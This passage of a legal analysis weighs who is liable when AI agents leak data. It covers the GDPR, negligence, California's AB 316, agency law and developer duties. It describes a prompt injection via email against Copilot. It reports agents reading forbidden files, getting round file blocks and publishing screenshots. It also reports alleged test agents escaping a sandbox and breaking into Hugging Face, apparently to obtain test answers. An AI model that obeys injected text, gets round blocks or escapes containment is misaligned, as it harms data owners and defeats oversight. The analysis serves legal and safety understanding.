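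In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's work email and files. An attacker only had to send an email containing hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email to answer an ordinary question, it could put internal information into a web address that the user's browser then contacted without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw and said that no customers were affected.

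An attacker who obtains personal data this way is a controller of what he takes, and probably a criminal. The CJEU held in the case about Bulgaria's tax agency that a firm isn't excused merely because a criminal caused the disclosure. The firm can still show that its security was appropriate, but that would be difficult if its agent could read text from strangers, open files containing secrets and contact any address on the internet. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and an attack of this kind generally needs all three. Using invented customers in the payment test would have kept out both the attacker's text and the real records.

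The provider's position is weaker here than with a forbidden file, because nobody at the firm gave the instruction that the provider's model followed. The firm would argue that the provider processed data on a stranger's instructions. The provider would answer that the firm's software supplied the stranger's text as part of the work and then carried out the command. It would add that developers have made these attacks less successful but haven't eliminated them, and that the GDPR doesn't require perfect security. Much would depend on whether the provider had protections that it left off by default.

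### Foreseeing an act nobody planned

A negligence claim usually fails if the defendant could not have foreseen the harm, but courts don't normally require the defendant to have foreseen the exact sequence of events. A firm may therefore be liable even if no person planned what its agent did. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole in Edinburgh. A boy knocked one in, and an unforeseeable explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords found the workmen's employer liable because burns from an unattended lamp were foreseeable.

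Similarly, it may be enough that a firm could have foreseen an agent with a GitHub login putting internal material in the wrong place, even if it did not foresee a public repository full of screenshots. Each published incident also makes the next one easier to foresee. A firm whose agents posted screenshots in July 2026 can say that hardly anyone had heard of the problem, but that defence would be much less convincing after Glow's report.

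The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in effect since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the plaintiff's harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow, and notes that some AI developers had tried the argument.

Suppose a client in California sues the firm because its agent leaked the client's source code. The firm can't defend itself by saying that the agent opened the folder on its own, and neither can the provider if the client sues it too. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that the law expressly allows the firm to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the leak, that something else caused the harm, or that the provider was partly at fault. The statute refers to the comparative fault of a "person or entity", which an agent presumably isn't, so a jury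 that thought the agent's behaviour explained most of the leak would have to divide the blame among the firm, the provider and anyone else involved.

AB 316 may change fewer outcomes than it seems to. Californians were already responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. Although a defendant can no longer argue that the agent acted by itself, it can still argue that no reasonable firm would have expected an agent to do that. The law mainly shifts the dispute to what the defendant knew and what precautions it took.

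Those are also the main points in the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents escaped from an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

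Bonta doesn't need to show that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to attack. He alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, of which it had publicly disclosed 27.

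OpenAI responds that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab", and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI may have a fair complaint about being the only defendant, but this argument helps it less on foreseeability, because it is hard to call a problem unexpected when every major lab has identified it.

No court has ruled on these allegations. They concern agents in OpenAI's own tests, not a customer's agent that sends a file to its provider. The claims rest on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance. AB 316 refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so it is uncertain how it would apply when the plaintiff is the state. But if the foreseeability argument succeeds, someone suing over a leak could use it against any company that kept running an agent after warnings about its behaviour.

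### Making the deployer answer for everything

Legal scholars and courts allocate responsibility for an agent's actions in several ways. The simplest is the regulators' approach, which holds whoever deploys the agent responsible for everything it does. Desai and Riedl defend a broad version in *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), arguing that humans are responsible for what AI agents do and that agents shouldn't have legal personhood, however much they resemble human agents. They also think that how programs interact with each other provides good ways to control agents, perhaps better than the rules for human agents.

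The deployer sets the task, grants the permissions and benefits from the work, and its customers know whom to sue. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline in effect argued that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

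The main objection to the rule is that a deployer can't inspect or correct the model. In Glow's study, agents built on several different models found the same workaround at more than 300 organisations, which suggests a common cause that no single deployer could have fixed. Defenders of the rule can reply that the deployer may recover the cost from its provider, but this works poorly when the contract limits the provider's liability to a year's fees. The customers are protected, but the provider, which could change the model, has little financial reason to do so. The rule also fails when the deployer is a private person, since someone whose agent reads her own mailbox usually has no duties under the GDPR.

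### Treating the agent like an employee

Agency law, which covers people who act for others, could offer a rule that draws finer distinctions. An employer is liable for what employees do within the scope of their jobs, but generally not for independent conduct that serves no purpose of the employer. If the same rule applied to AI agents, the agent's goal would matter. A firm would be liable in the cases of the forbidden .env file and the public screenshots, because the agent was doing the firm's work in both. It would have a better defence if an agent abandoned the payment test and began copying customer records for an unrelated reason.

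Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), finds agency law useful for describing the problems, such as agents with too much discretion and principals who know less than their agents do. He is less confident about the traditional solutions, because the incentives, supervision and penalties that employers use to control human agents may not work on software that acts at great speed and makes decisions nobody can interpret. An agent that leaks a file also can't be punished as an employee could, by being fired or sued, because it has no job or money to lose.

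The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, even if it malfunctions in ways nobody anticipated. Under that approach, responsibility returns to the deployer. The electronic-agent statutes don't change this, because they govern whether a contract exists, not who pays when software discloses a secret.

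The employee comparison is also misleading about whom the agent works for. An employee owes loyalty to her employer. A coding agent takes its tasks from the firm, but the provider trained and runs its model and can change the agent's behaviour overnight without the firm's agreement. If an agency kept retraining a temporary worker during his assignment, a court would want to know what the agency had taught him.

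### A duty on the developer

That is the case for placing a duty on the companies that make agents and models. They can change a default once for all their users, and they are likely to learn how often their agents open forbidden files. In the case of the screenshot leaks, one change removed the reason for the workaround. On 1 September 2026, GitHub released a version of its command-line tool that can attach images to a pull request, a feature developers had been requesting since 2020. A duty limited to model providers would not have covered GitHub, which had the easiest fix.

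A developer would object that it doesn't know what is secret. The customer export looks like any other data file, and a model provider can't tell that the 500 people in it are real. Reading .env is also sometimes necessary. If an agent asked about every file, users would tire of the questions and approve everything, as they did with the saved commands that ended up on GitHub. The developer would also say that the firm chose to give the agent access.

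These objections are strong against a duty to prevent every leak, but weaker against a duty to supply safe defaults. In each of the four situations, both the firm and the maker could have taken a fairly cheap precaution:

| What the agent does | What the firm could do | What the maker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a file nobody mentioned | Keep real keys and records out of the project | Hide the values in settings files by default |
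| Reads a forbidden file | Enforce the ban in the operating system | Make its own file block hold against scripts too |
| Publishes data or opens an account | Withhold the permission | Require a person's approval by default |
| Follows an attacker's text | Restrict which addresses the agent can contact | Require approval before data go to a new address |

The GDPR doesn't directly require an agent's maker to take precautions. Its rule on data protection by design applies to controllers, and its preamble merely encourages software producers to take data protection into account. The rule therefore doesn't apply to a company that only makes agent software and receives no personal data, though the Council's draft amendments would extend the rule to processors.

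The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer. Its main requirements are due to apply from 11 December 2027 to software sold in the EU that can connect to other devices or networks, which would normally include an agent installed on a laptop. Manufacturers will have to ship products with secure default settings and limit the data a product processes to what its intended purpose requires. This limit covers data "personal or other", so it would protect a payment key as well as a customer's address. It may be hard to enforce against a general-purpose agent, because its maker can describe the intended purpose as almost anything the user asks for.
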